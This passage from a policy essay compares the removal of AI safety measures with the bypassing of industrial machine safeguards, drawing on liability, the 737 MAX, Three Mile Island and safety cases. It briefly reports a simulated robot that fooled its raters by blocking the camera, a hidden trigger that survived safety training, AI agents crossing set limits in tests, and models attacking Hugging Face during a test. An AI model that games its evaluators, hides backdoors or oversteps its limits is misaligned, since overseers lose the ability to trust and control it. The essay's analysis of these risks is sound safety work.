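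Liability is limited, though, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Hatz describes proposals to borrow from nuclear law, which often makes the plant's operator liable, caps the amount and requires insurance or a government guarantee. In the example, a $5 billion cap would make the developer liable for a tenth of the disaster's cost, and the developer would still save money by dropping the measure.

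### Measures that may not work

A fence clearly keeps people away from a robot, and engineers can state how well the electronics behind a gate or a light curtain work. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes how they rate a safety function by the probability that it fails when needed. A light curtain that fails to stop the robot once in 1,000 interruptions has a failure probability of 0.1%.

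AI developers seldom have quantitative estimates of risk. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) quotes the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in which 96 experts concluded that in many cases even the best technical protections lacked the quantitative risk estimates available in other safety-critical fields. One reason is that good behaviour in a test can be misleading. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes a simulated robot that researchers trained to grasp an object by having people rate its attempts. The robot learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which three standard kinds of training failed to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave.

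Whether dropping the measure is a mistake depends on how well it works. The table varies only the effect of the $100 million measure in the example.

| Cut in the chance of disaster | Worth to society | Worth to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 1 percentage point | $500 million | $50 million |
| 0.2 percentage points | $100 million | $10 million |
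| 0.1 percentage points | $50 million | $5 million |

If the measure cuts the chance by less than 0.2 percentage points, dropping it is right for everyone, and the money could pay for something better. If it cuts the chance by 0.2 to 2 points, the developer gains by dropping it, but society should want to keep it. When experts can't agree whether the true figure is 0.1 or 1, a developer that wants to drop the measure can honestly say that nobody has shown it to be worth the cost.

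Doubt about whether AI safety measures work makes people more likely to remove them than to remove machine safeguards, but the average removal does less harm because some of the removed measures were doing little. Some may even have been harmful. Hatz reports a model in which spending on safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

Barkett and colleagues suggest telling sound revisions from erosion by looking at when companies change their safety policies. The changes should follow new safety findings if companies are learning, or competitors' moves if they are giving in to pressure. By this test, Anthropic's rewriting of its commitment to pause looks like a response to pressure, since its chief scientist cited how fast competitors were moving. Barkett and colleagues leave a count across all companies to future research.

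### One decision for all users

An operator who bypasses a safeguard with a spare actuator changes one machine, but a developer that removes a filter changes the product for all its customers. If 1,000 workshops have one machine each, and each machine has a 27% chance of running with a defeated safeguard, the number of affected machines will almost always be between 240 and 300. If a single company decides for 1,000 customers and has the same 27% chance of removing a measure, the expected number of customers affected is still 270, but either all of them will lose the protection or none will. The German surveys can suggest a rate for thousands of workshops, but that rate is little help in predicting what four or five companies will do.

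When a developer removes an AI model's safeguards, the effects also spread further. Bypassing a switch on one press doesn't make presses elsewhere more dangerous, but a criminal anywhere can use an unprotected model to get help with a cyberattack.

On the other hand, a few large companies are easier to watch. The Roots of Progress reports that American states in the early days of factory regulation typically had fewer than one inspector per thousand shops. A government could afford a team of inspectors for each leading AI developer. Large firms also have more to lose from bad publicity and more money for safety staff. U.S. Steel and DuPont set up some of the first safety programmes even before the new liability laws, and the later German survey found less defeating of safeguards in large firms than in small ones. Large AI companies should therefore be somewhat less likely to remove safety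 measures, although the race models suggest that a few companies can still push each other into taking risks.

This advantage disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who downloads them can then decide which safety measures to keep. There are as many of these people as there are machine operators, and inspectors can't check on them by visiting a factory.

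The harm from a single removal also depends on what other protection people have. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues for defences spread across society instead of a strategy based mainly on keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, which relies on a single chokepoint. If hospitals and power companies had already repaired the weaknesses in their software, a developer that removed its filter against hacking would do less damage. Those repairs would not make the removal less likely, and might give the developer another excuse for it.

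### What an inspector can find

A skipped safety step in AI training is harder for an inspector to spot than a wire across a machine's switch. A developer can leave part of the safety examples out of a training run without any visible trace, and the finished model may seem normal for months. Hatz found that the difficulty of verifying software comes up throughout the literature on nuclear lessons. One proposal is to monitor the chips instead, because they are physical objects and few companies make them. But counting chips can show at most that a large training run took place, not whether the developer skipped a safety step.

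Even a regulator with the power to stop a product can fail to prevent unsafe changes to its software. Barkett and colleagues describe the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with a program that pushed the nose down in certain rare situations. During development, Boeing gave the program more control over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers overruled agency engineers who raised concerns. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor data set off the program.

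AI developers write and run most of their own safety tests and interpret the results, with less outside supervision than Boeing had. A developer who removes a safety measure is therefore less likely to be caught than a factory owner who does the same, which makes removal more likely.

Software can log every bypass by a user, while a factory would need a tamper-proof recorder on every door to get figures as good as Anthropic's. But a log discourages bypassing only if someone reads it and acts on it. The company that holds the log also sells the product, and it may not want to annoy customers who like working without prompts.

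### Rare disasters

In 1910 the reformer Crystal Eastman published a study of work accidents in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where 526 people had died at work within twelve months. There were enough deaths for her to sort them by cause. In the steel mills, for example, cranes had killed 42 people and explosions of hot metal had killed 22. When accidents are frequent, people can also tell quickly whether a safeguard works. A steelworks with 1,000 employees working 2,000 hours each would have about 160 injuries a year at the 1907 rate and about 20 at the 1939 rate, so its managers would notice the difference within months.

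Removing a measure against a rare disaster gives no such signal. Suppose removing it raises the chance of a disaster from 1% to 2% a year. The chance of ten years without a disaster then falls from 90% to 82%. After ten quiet years, the developer has almost no evidence about whether removing the measure was a mistake, but it has ten years of savings. If people drop safeguards because nothing seems to go wrong, they are likely to drop these measures even more readily. Removing them is also likely to do more harm. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large AI failure might be impossible to recover from, or too hard to understand for anyone to learn from it as investigators learned from Challenger.

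AI systems produce plenty of small failures, such as deleted files, which could serve as warnings if someone collects them. Before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators had got used to handling minor faults with improvised workarounds that they didn't systematically report. Barkett and colleagues recommend a reporting system for AI like the one in American aviation, where staff can report problems anonymously and without blame. The incidents of summer 2026 show that AI companies react when a failure is serious and public enough, so they get some feedback, though it is poorer than in a factory.

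### Removals that nobody can reverse

An owner can fit a guard to a thirty-year-old press, but restoring a safeguard is even easier for a developer that runs its AI model on its own computers. It can switch a filter back on for all its customers in an afternoon, while guarding the presses in a thousand workshops would take years. If removing the filter was a mistake, it therefore needn't do lasting harm, provided that someone notices in time.

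A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies. Hatz notes that published weights have no direct parallel in nuclear technology. If the developer cut safety tests short before publishing, it can finish them later, but it can no longer act on the results for people who already have the model. Removing a safety measure for such a model is therefore more harmful than anything in the record of bypassed machine safeguards, and it calls for stronger proof beforehand. Robots also don't act against their guards, whereas AI agents have crossed set limits in tests, so removing an AI safety measure may do more harm than leaving a robot's safety gate open.

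### Industrial safety as a model for AI

Researchers and commentators disagree about whether industrial safety is a good model for AI. They mostly discuss which methods would make AI safe, but their arguments are also relevant to whether people will keep those methods in place.

*Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) describes the case closest to the robot cell. In 1979, a one-ton robot killed Robert Williams at a Ford casting plant. His colleagues had decided the robot was working too slowly, and he had climbed into a storage rack to help. Schneier and Ottenheimer argue that accidents are preventable when people discuss them openly and experts examine them. Their best example is the steam boiler. Companies claimed that large steam machines were too complex to regulate hastily, until a disaster at a shoe factory in 1905 led to safety rules and engineers insisted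 on analysing the risks.

The boiler example is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI is too complicated to regulate. But as Schneier and Ottenheimer acknowledge, regulation has usually followed a major disaster, and waiting for one is a poor plan if it could be far worse than a boiler explosion. The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* agrees that people used to die before safety measures arrived, but points out that society now expects drugs and consumer products to be tested before they go on sale. Regulators therefore have an industrial precedent besides early factories, and could require an AI model to pass tests before it is sold, as a new drug must.

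Korzekwa rejects testing a finished AI system and then allowing its release, arguing that nobody can yet test reliably whether such a system is safe. This is a serious problem for any rule that depends on a pass mark, but it also makes the factory pattern more likely to recur, because a developer can more easily argue for dropping a test of doubtful value.

He also objects that AI can do harm before its release. This weakens the comparison with product safety, which mainly protects customers, but not the comparison with workplace safety, which also covers testing and maintenance. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the rules for people who enter a robot cell are a better model for AI laboratories than product safety rules.

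Korzekwa's remaining objection is that the costs of an AI disaster would be "almost entirely external", meaning they would fall on people outside the company. The history of workers' compensation suggests that a law can make the company bear such costs, but only up to the amount it can pay. Korzekwa himself thinks rules modelled on product safety may be useful when combined with other rules.

Dobbe defends a different part of industrial safety called system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in how machines, people and organisations work together. One reason for this approach, given in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), is that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. Dobbe points out that a system can also be safe with an unreliable component. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but planes can still fly safely because pilots get fresh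 measurements and know how to respond to a sudden change.

If this is right, the harm from removing an AI safety measure depends on the setting in which the system is used. Taking a filter off a model that drafts advertising may do no harm, while the same change could kill someone if the model advises on drug doses. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because nobody can say what safety requires without knowing how people will use the system. This argument is convincing for drug doses but less so for instructions on making nerve gas, which a developer can reasonably refuse to provide in almost any setting.

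Engineers can track such dependencies with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry introduced the safety case in 1965, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. A developer with a safety case would have to rewrite the argument whenever it removed a measure the argument relied on, so removals would be harder to overlook.

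A developer could still write a bad safety argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes arguments by analogy, such as the claim that a new diagnostic tool is safe because it shares its design with one that hospitals have used safely for two years. The paper warns that such arguments get weaker as the systems diverge. A developer in a hurry could use one to skip tests on a new model, even if it differs from its predecessor in the abilities that matter for safety.

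Some AI accidents might happen even if nobody removed a safeguard. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports Maas's argument that AI is prone to "normal accidents", which arise from a system's complexity rather than from anyone's misconduct. He points to the opacity of AI systems, the speed at which they interact and the competition between developers. If he is right, a factory-style campaign against bypassing safeguards would address only part of the danger.

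The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* is more optimistic and treats accidents and arms races in AI much like those of earlier technologies. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the essay as arguing that established safety engineering can deal with accidents and that markets often reward caution. The evidence is that Waymo, a careful developer of self-driving cars, has succeeded while Uber and Tesla have had trouble. But when a self-driving car hits someone, it happens on a public street, and everyone can find out who made the car. Passengers also risk their own lives, so they have a reason to choose the careful company. A company whose chatbot helps someone break into a hospital's network may lose no customers, particularly if nobody finds out which chatbot it was.

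Barkett and colleagues, who defend the comparison with past disasters, concede that AI developers are far more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage. Many employ large safety teams and publish research on how their own models could go wrong. This should make them less likely to remove safeguards, but perhaps not by much, since Ajin's managers also knew about the danger. Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend giving safety staff the authority to stop a release and preventing managers under pressure to launch from overruling them.
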